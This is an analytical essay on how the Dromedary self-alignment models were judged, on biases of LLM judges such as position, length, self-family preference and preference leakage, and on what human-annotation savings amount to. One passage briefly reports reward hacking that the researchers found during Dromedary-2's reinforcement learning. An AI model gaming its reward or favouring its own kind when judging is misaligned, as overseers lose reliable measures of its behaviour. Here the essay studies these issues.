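The effect of one input can also depend on the others. When Hewitt and colleagues removed each of their three rules separately, the win rate fell by 14.0, 10.1 and 8.1 percentage points. These losses add up to 32.2 points, but the three rules together had raised the win rate by only 22.0. The gain therefore can't be divided into a fixed share for each rule, and the same may be true of gains from principles and exemplars.

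A rerun would therefore need at least four versions: principles and exemplars, principles only, exemplars only, and neither. Running these on both the original LLaMA and a recent base model such as Olmo 3 would help separate the two explanations for why an input makes no difference. If the exemplars mattered for LLaMA but not for Olmo 3, the most likely reason would be the assistant data in Olmo 3's pretraining.

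## GPT-4 as judge and as a hidden guide to design

Hewitt, Lin, Sharma and their colleagues all used language models to judge which version of an assistant was better, as did the main evaluations of both Dromedary models. If researchers have GPT-4 score a finished assistant, bias in its judgments would make the reported score misleading but wouldn't change the assistant. But if they use the scores to choose between prompts, principles, settings or *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at different points in training), GPT-4's preferences help shape the assistant, even though annotation counts don't include these scores.

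### How the Dromedary models scored

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary's conversational ability on the Vicuna project's 80 questions, which GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 also rated the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Dromedary beat Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It did better than Alpaca and Vicuna on questions that need reasoning, such as mathematics, coding and rough numerical estimates. It fell short of ChatGPT and Vicuna mainly on knowledge, role-play, common sense and writing, which Sun and colleagues say need well-organised answers.

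In this test, Dromedary's prompt included two worked conversations, one about a coding problem and one about renewable energy, which Sun and colleagues added to improve its answers. The renewable energy conversation came from the Vicuna project's software. The headline count of five exemplars includes neither conversation, though Dromedary showed similar strengths and weaknesses without them.

OpenAI's technology also graded the written answers on TruthfulQA, through models specially trained for the purpose.

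| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b | 57% | 53% |
| Alpaca-65b | 47% | 47% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 60% | 59% |
| Dromedary | 72% | 61% |
| Vicuna-13b | 84% | 84% |

Some of Dromedary's results don't depend on a judge. It scored 83% on the multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 77% for LLaMA, 79% for Alpaca and 87% for ChatGPT. It beat GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, with 69%, but Sun and colleagues ranked its answers by a modified method and took GPT-4's result from OpenAI.

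GPT-4's ranking of Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat depended on the questions. It put Dromedary-2 ahead on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests, it preferred LLaMA-2-Chat to Text-Davinci-003 92.7% of the time and Dromedary-2 to Text-Davinci-003 only 88.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues report the AlpacaEval results in an appendix. Dromedary-2 beat LLaMA-2-Chat on tests with answer keys, including one on coding (40.6% against 35.0%).

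Neither paper includes human ratings. The first lists human evaluation as future work. The second acknowledges that many regard it as the gold standard but defers it because it is not always scalable or reproducible.

### Length, position and family

Judges tend to favour longer answers, and both Dromedary models were trained in ways that made their answers longer. In the Vicuna test, GPT-4's instructions listed detail as a criterion, so a longer answer could score better even if GPT-4 had no bias towards length. The version of AlpacaEval used for Dromedary-2 lacked the length correction that its creators added later.

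Two hand-picked examples from the Dromedary-2 paper suggest that reinforcement learning did more than lengthen the model's answers. Asked about quantum superposition, the model wrote two short paragraphs before this training, and an introduction, four numbered points and a summary after it. Asked for a remainder on division by 4, it answered 8 before the training, which is impossible, and 0 after it, which is correct. A judge could reward either change, and the overall score doesn't show how much each contributed.

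The order of the answers also affects the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare one another's answers to 194 requests, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so random error can't explain the result. The judges systematically chose by position, mostly favoring the answer they saw first.

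Awuni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether judges favour models from their own family. No model graded its own answers. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families would be misleading, because Qwen's answers might simply be better. They instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, the advantage of family $f$ is

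$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f).$$

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, an advantage of 7.6 percentage points. Every family had an advantage, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. The advantage did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human judgements of quality on a subset of the pairs. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten of a recent AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.09 points.

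A likely cause is that judges favour text they can easily predict. Judges assigned tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability of tokens in other families' answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a test that removed writing style. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. Without labels showing which model had picked each set, the judges showed no preference for their own choices. With labels, they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually picked them.

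The size of the family effect also varies by task. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, reports advantages of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for LLaMA, but a disadvantage of 2.8 for Qwen. None of these measurements includes GPT-4, so they are only a rough guide to how it scored ChatGPT's answers.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour models that learned from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests. They trained copies of a base model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the trained copies.

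Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The leakage score for two teachers is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right).$$

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. The table shows the scores for Mistral-7B students with GPT and Gemini models as teachers and judges.

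| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, same requests | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, different requests | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. When the two teachers were GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. All the large scores in the main experiment came from pairs that included Gemini.

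Li and colleagues found that the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests much of the bias is a preference for a familiar style.

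In Dromedary's evaluation, the models most obviously related to the judge were two competitors, Vicuna and Alpaca, which had learned from older OpenAI models. The 2.8% score is for the relation in the table most similar to this one, but a more direct test found a larger bias. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's mistakes favoured the student. Its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people had preferred the other answer than when they had preferred the student's.

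If GPT-4 had the same bias in Dromedary's evaluation, Dromedary beat Alpaca despite it, and the loss to Vicuna may overstate the difference between Dromedary and Vicuna. Dromedary's ChatGPT-like exemplars could have given it some of the same advantage. But when Li and colleagues put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt instead of training on the teacher's answers, the leakage score was −2.7%. Dromedary falls somewhere between these two conditions because it was trained on answers that a base model generated from prompts containing such exemplars.

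### How well judges agree with people

The case for using model judges is that people disagree with one another too. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes this as comparable to agreement between human annotators. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) goes further, concluding from several papers that well-prompted judges match or exceed the agreement between people on subjective questions. This evidence is directly relevant to the Dromedary models because it includes GPT-4 and ordinary chat requests.

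Agreement can be much lower in other settings. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five judges, including GPT-4, with people who rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Quality rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
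|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer invented facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the last two qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The judges did better on the first quality, which raters could check against the request.

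Mukherjee and colleagues also show how easily the choice of comparison can make a judge look better. Comparing judges with the average of three people would have raised the first correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the figure for two people, because an average is a steadier target than one person's opinion. Their languages and questions differ from those in the Dromedary tests, so the low correlations may not apply there, but they are a reason to be cautious about general claims that judges match people.

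Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for one position, but it turns every reversed verdict into a tie and so discards information. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to find the internal signals behind a judge's position and length biases and switch them off. The method requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4. Li and colleagues reduced GPT-4's bias from 17.8 points to 7.3 by estimating it on separate data and adjusting the scores. Changing the judge's instructions didn't help.

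The evidence on panels of judges is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a finding that several small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging judges mostly reinforced what the judges already agreed on. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences. A team that uses fewer human labels in training may therefore still need some to get a judge it can trust.

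### When scores guide the design

The Dromedary papers document using GPT-4's scores only to report results. Neither paper mentions using the scores to choose anything, so any such use is only a suspicion.

The training details of Dromedary-2 give the strongest grounds for suspecting that GPT-4 guided design choices. Sun and colleagues made two passes through their reinforcement learning data but usually found "the best results" after 100 to 200 steps. At 576 answers per step, two passes through all 157,500 requests would take about 550 steps, so the best checkpoints probably came well before the end. They must have compared checkpoints, but they don't say how. They could have used GPT-4's scores, tests with answer keys or their own reading of the outputs. They say they found the three kinds of reward hacking by inspecting outputs themselves, so GPT-4 didn't guide every decision.

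The bonus for longer answers is a different kind of documented case. Sun and colleagues cited the MT-Bench paper as part of their evidence for the bonus, so existing findings about other assistants' preferences shaped the reward without anyone having to score versions of Dromedary-2.

Other researchers have openly used a judge in designing an assistant. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as critic and evaluator, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's scores to choose an exemplar.

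A simple calculation shows what such a choice can do to a score. Suppose a team has written ten prompts that are all equally good. With any of them, the assistant would beat a reference model exactly half the time over an unlimited number of questions. The team tests each prompt on 80 questions, with no ties. The standard error of each win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{80}}\approx 0.056,$$

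or 5.6 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. The winning prompt is therefore expected to score about 58.6%, which is 8.6 points too high. On 80 new questions, its expected score would fall back to 50%.

Real inflation would usually be smaller, because the ten versions would tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation would be about 6.1 points. Ties would reduce it further.

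Testing on new questions doesn't remove a judge's bias. If GPT-4 favours long answers and one prompt produces them, that prompt will tend to win on any set of questions that GPT-4 grades. People, or a judge with different preferences, would have to compare the answers to reveal the problem.

Picking one of ten options gives the team at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits of information about how an assistant should behave. The 800 verdicts behind the choice could have conveyed up to 800 bits, but the team keeps only which option won. The 320,000 preference pairs used to train Dromedary-2's reward model could convey up to 320,000 bits. Selection can therefore distort a score much more than it adds to what a model learns. A few bits can still have a visible effect. For example, choosing a prompt that asks for long answers changes the length of every answer.

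### A precedent for counting selection

Researchers had met this problem before self-alignment became popular. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) examined claims that a model could learn a task from a handful of examples. Many papers making such claims had used a much larger set of labelled examples to choose the prompt or the training settings, which Perez and colleagues call *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, researchers make every choice using only the few examples they report.

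They tested the difference on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had up to 16 prompts and gave the model five examples. One way to choose a prompt without extra data is cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate on average than the best prompts, which the researchers identified with held-out examples. The largest version of GPT-3 needed the extra data as much as smaller models did. Cross-validation found the best prompt for that model only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

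Training settings showed the same pattern. ADAPET had appeared to be the best few-shot method on a standard set of language tasks. But when Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings using only the 32 training examples, its average score fell below those of two earlier methods.

They recommend that researchers count every example used to decide on any part of a method, including its prompts and training objectives. Researchers should also report all the prompts they considered and how many times they ran the final test, and avoid settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. The last recommendation is relevant to Dromedary's renewable energy conversation, because the Vicuna project supplied both that conversation and the test questions. It is unknown whether the Vicuna team used those questions to choose the conversation.

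The analogy with self-alignment is imperfect because the held-out examples in these experiments had known answers, while GPT-4's verdict on a piece of advice is an opinion. But a wrong or biased verdict can influence a choice as easily as a correct one, which is a reason to report the source of the verdicts as well as their number. If the Dromedary team had used GPT-4's scores on the 80 Vicuna questions to choose even one prompt, the rule would add 80 examples to the 216 texts already counted. That would be negligible beside InstructGPT's 77,000 annotations, but it would increase Dromedary's total by more than a third.

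## What the savings amount to under different ways of counting

Perez and colleagues would count every example that helped researchers choose any part of a method. That is one of several reasonable rules, and Dromedary-2's saving over LLaMA-2-Chat depends heavily on which rule a reader applies.

### Four ways to count

- *New annotations* are the texts and labels that people produced for the project itself. This count tells a team how much it would have to write if everything else it needs already exists.
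- *All human data after pretraining* adds whatever the project took from earlier ones, including requests and preferences.
- *Dependence on aligned proprietary models* has no natural unit. It covers answers, labels, requests and style that came from assistants such as ChatGPT, and it shows whether the method would work if they didn't exist.
- *Money or hours* puts a price on human work. The price can be what the project paid, or what it would cost to replace everything the project used.

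The table applies the first three counts, and the prices follow further below.

| Way of counting | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| New annotations | 50 short texts | 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preferences |
| All human data after pretraining | The same texts, 320,000 preferences and 157,500 requests | The same annotations, up to 1.5 million public preferences, and public instruction data |
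| Dependence on aligned proprietary models | Requests from ChatGPT's users, exemplars in ChatGPT's style, preferences between Anthropic models' replies | Public preference data from Anthropic and OpenAI |

The 50 texts are the six exemplars and all 44 principles and rules, including those that the headline omits. Meta collected almost 29,000 times as many annotations as there are texts.

On the second count, the ratio falls to about six to one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, lists 2,919,326 comparisons, about half of them from public datasets. One of these is SHP, which Meta, unlike the Dromedary-2 team, lists as human preference data. The ratio is rough because it treats a request and a ranking as equal amounts of work. Meta also trained on only a sample of the public comparisons, and the total doesn't separately count the request its annotators wrote for each new comparison.

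Leaving requests out of the total would be hard to justify today. Lambert reports that, apart from preferences, developers now rely on people mainly to write requests, which determine the topics a model trains on, and to provide data for very difficult tasks.

The two models are close on the third count. Neither paper reports training on ChatGPT's answers, and both teams used preference data from Anthropic. Dromedary-2 probably relied more on ChatGPT, through its requests and exemplars.

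### Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues also tested Dromedary-2 before its reinforcement learning stage on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

| Model | Average | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 6.88 | 7.04 | 6.73 |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 6.91 | 7.48 | 6.34 |
| Finished Dromedary-2 | 7.37 | 7.77 | 6.96 |

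At the earlier stage, the model had learned only from answers that LLaMA-2 wrote with the exemplars and 17 principles in its prompt. The reward model, which drew on 320,000 human preferences, had not yet been used. The middle row is therefore the paper's best evidence for a real saving. Without any preference labels, new or reused, the model scored about as well as one trained on more than a million. Its lead of 0.03 is not meaningful, since a single answer rated five points higher would account for it.

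The early Dromedary-2 scored 0.44 points higher than LLaMA-2-Chat on first questions but 0.39 lower on follow-ups, a difference the averages don't show. A likely reason is that Sun and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, whereas Meta's new comparisons averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue. LLaMA-2-Chat's human data may have given it some skill at conversation that Dromedary-2 lacked.

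Reinforcement learning then added 0.46 points. The share of this gain that came from human preferences is unknown, because the same stage introduced the model's own comparisons, 14 more principles, mathematics problems and a bonus for length.

Sun and colleagues also applied their reinforcement learning to LLaMA-2-Chat, whose score rose only from 6.88 to 6.95. Perhaps the reward model could add little to a model already trained on human preferences. But the team used different principles in that run and stopped after 100 steps, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

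Results on TruthfulQA are similar. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 75% before reinforcement learning to 84% after it. LLaMA-2-Chat scored 64%, though Meta may have used a slightly different grading model.

Users, employees and volunteers wrote 110,000 of the 150,000 requests used in the supervised stage, so the early model depended on requests from people as much as the finished one did. These scores therefore don't show that the method can work without such requests. They also don't show that people would find the two assistants equally good, because GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench.

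### Comparing methods on the same base model

Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat share a base model, so they share whatever supervision its pretraining text contained. This gives Sun and colleagues a good defence against part of the charge of hidden supervision. Let $s(b,m)$ be the score of an assistant made from base model $b$ by method $m$, and split it into three parts:

$$s(b,m)=h(b)+g(m)+i(b,m).$$

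Here $h(b)$ is what the base model contributes under any method, $g(m)$ is what the method contributes on any base model, and $i(b,m)$ is how well the two suit each other. For two methods on the same base model,

$$s(b,m_1)-s(b,m_2)=g(m_1)-g(m_2)+i(b,m_1)-i(b,m_2).$$

The term $h(b)$ cancels because both methods start from LLaMA-2. The comparison between them would hold even if pretraining had taught LLaMA-2 a great deal about being an assistant. "From scratch" is a claim about how one assistant was made, so it involves no subtraction that would remove $h(b)$.

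The terms in $i$ don't cancel, so a result on one base model may not hold on another. Sharma and colleagues found that gains from AI feedback varied substantially between base model families. With URIAL's prompt, Llama-2-70B scored almost as well as its chat version, but Llama-3-8B scored two points below its own.

The first Dromedary is a good test of the argument because Sun and colleagues trained their own Alpaca on the same base model, LLaMA-65b. They used a comparable training method for both, adjusting a small set of added weights in the same part of the network. The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

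| Category | LLaMA-65b | Alpaca-65b | Dromedary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 71% | 76% | 91% |
| Helpful | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Honest | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Other | 84% | 86% | 81% |

Dromedary and Alpaca had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain Dromedary's lead on harmlessness. That lead is seven or eight questions out of about 50, and the two models score nearly the same on helpfulness and honesty.

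Including the base model in a comparison shows how much of a lead comes from one model's improvement and how much from the other's decline. On TruthfulQA, Dromedary's answers were truthful 25 percentage points more often than Alpaca's, but 15 of those points are Dromedary's improvement on LLaMA-65b and the other ten are Alpaca's decline. One of Dromedary-2's largest wins was on TydiQA, a test of questions in many languages, where it scored 64.3 and LLaMA-2-Chat scored 27.9. The base model scored 63.5, so Dromedary-2 had mostly kept an ability that LLaMA-2-Chat lost.

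The symmetry argument applies only to what the two models share, and Dromedary and Alpaca shared little after pretraining. Dromedary's seeds for difficult questions, which have no counterpart in Alpaca's recipe, gave it good practice for a test like TruthfulQA. Dromedary also trained on about seven times as many pairs, and its exemplars imitated ChatGPT, while Alpaca's answers came from the older Text-Davinci-003. Dromedary's lead could come from the requests, the exemplars, the principles or the amount of data. Training a second Alpaca on Text-Davinci-003's answers to Dromedary's requests would remove the differences in requests and amount of data.

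The argument fails altogether on the Vicuna project's questions. There, Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary with answers the Vicuna project had already collected from rival models, rather than with their own Alpaca-65b, and Dromedary's prompt included the two extra conversations. The comparison therefore controls for neither the base model nor the exemplars.

Dromedary-2's comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat is stronger because both teams also used HH-RLHF and SHP. The remaining differences include the ShareGPT requests, the ChatGPT-like exemplars and the bonus for long answers.

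### The price of a label

Estimates of what a preference label costs vary widely. Lambert puts the cost at about $1 to more than $10 for a label from a human and less than a cent for one from an AI model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on both human and AI labels, estimates that annotating a pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. The totals below apply these rates to the two projects.

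| Rate | 320,000 preferences reused for Dromedary-2 | 1,418,091 preferences new for LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 to $0.70 each | $32,000 to $224,000 | $142,000 to $993,000 |
| $1 to $10 each | $320,000 to $3.2 million | $1.4 million to $14 million |
| 10 seconds to 5 minutes each | 900 to 27,000 hours | 3,900 to 118,000 hours |

For Dromedary-2, these are replacement costs. The team paid nothing for the labels, half of which come from the votes of unpaid Reddit users. For LLaMA-2-Chat, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post from the week of the model's release, gives estimates of over $8 million and about $25 million at market rates. The post contains a correction partway through, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

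The price per label understates what a new team avoids by going without human data. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over roughly six weeks, as relatively small. Buyers expect to throw out much of the early data and may have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

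The clearest saving in Dromedary-2 comes from the comparisons the model made itself. It compared pairs of answers to 9,800 requests on each of ten principles, which makes 98,000 comparisons, and it made each one in both orders. At less than a cent per judgement, all 196,000 judgements would cost under $2,000. People paid $1 to $10 per comparison would have cost $98,000 to $980,000 to make each comparison once. The team ran its own model, so its actual expense was computing time, but the difference is large at any plausible price.

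Cheap labels usually depend on expensive labels that someone else paid for. Lambert says in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that model-generated data worked in assistant training only once models of GPT-4's class arrived, and that Llama 2 was not reliable enough. A project that buys labels from such a model saves money by relying more on a proprietary assistant. Dromedary-2 is a partial exception because a model built on LLaMA-2 made its comparisons, though its reward model started from human preferences.

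Cheaper labels can also be less useful for training. *RLTHF* (2025) trained models on preferences for conversations from HH-RLHF and for summaries of online posts, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their outputs with those of the same model before preference training. With human labels, the trained model won 55.7% of comparisons on conversations and 60.2% on summaries. With labels from GPT-4o, it won 49.2% and 59.2%. The AI labels were almost as good as human ones for summaries but had no visible benefit for conversations. A mixture in which people labelled only the 6% to 7% of pairs selected by the method did better than either. A team that can afford some human labels may therefore get better value from a mixture than from AI labels alone.

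### Whether reused data is free

A public dataset costs the next project almost nothing. If 160,000 human preferences cost $1.6 million to collect and 100 projects use them, each project's share is $16,000, and one more download adds no human work. Meta, for example, trained its first reward models on public preferences while it waited for its own, then kept the public data in the training mixture because it did no visible harm.

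With such data, Dromedary-2's reward model agreed with people about 72% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, as often as Meta's helpfulness reward model did. The saving is therefore real for a team working in English on general requests.

That result comes from a public test set, however, and public preferences transfer less well to a new model's answers. In *Llama 2*, Meta tested several judges on its own helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAssistant's reward model scored 53.8%, and SteamSHP-XL, which was trained on the SHP data, scored 52.8%. GPT-4 scored 58.6% and Meta's own reward model 63.2%. Meta's model had an advantage because it was trained on comparisons of the same kind, but developers pay for new labels to get that advantage.

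Old preferences can favor the wrong answers when a developer cares about a different value. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, SteamSHP-XL agreed with people only 34.2% of the time, so it chose the more harmful answer in about two thirds of cases. Reddit's voters had rewarded helpful replies to ordinary questions, but a helpful reply to a harmful request is often the more harmful one. A model's own judgement may not be a reliable substitute either, since Dromedary-2's verdicts on harmlessness were near chance before reinforcement learning.

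Data that is free to download also took people time to produce. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. These assumptions are deliberately low. Under them, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce. Even so, the training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

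LLaMA-2 trained on 2 trillion tokens. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, that text would cost about $3.2 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rates, more than 100 times the highest estimate for Meta's preference labels. Both assistants benefited equally from the text, so counting it doesn't change which method saved more. The figure is also a better measure of what developers might owe writers than of supervision, since most of those writers were not demonstrating how an assistant should behave.

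The practical objection to treating reused data as free is that the next project may have none to reuse. *RLTHF* points out that when data is specialised or private, an organisation's own experts may be the only people able to see and label the examples. A hospital that wanted an assistant to follow its own rules on patient records could not download preference data about those rules. The same problem arises with languages. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages, which cover 35 languages. A team working in any other language would have to find its own volunteers or pay people to do the work.
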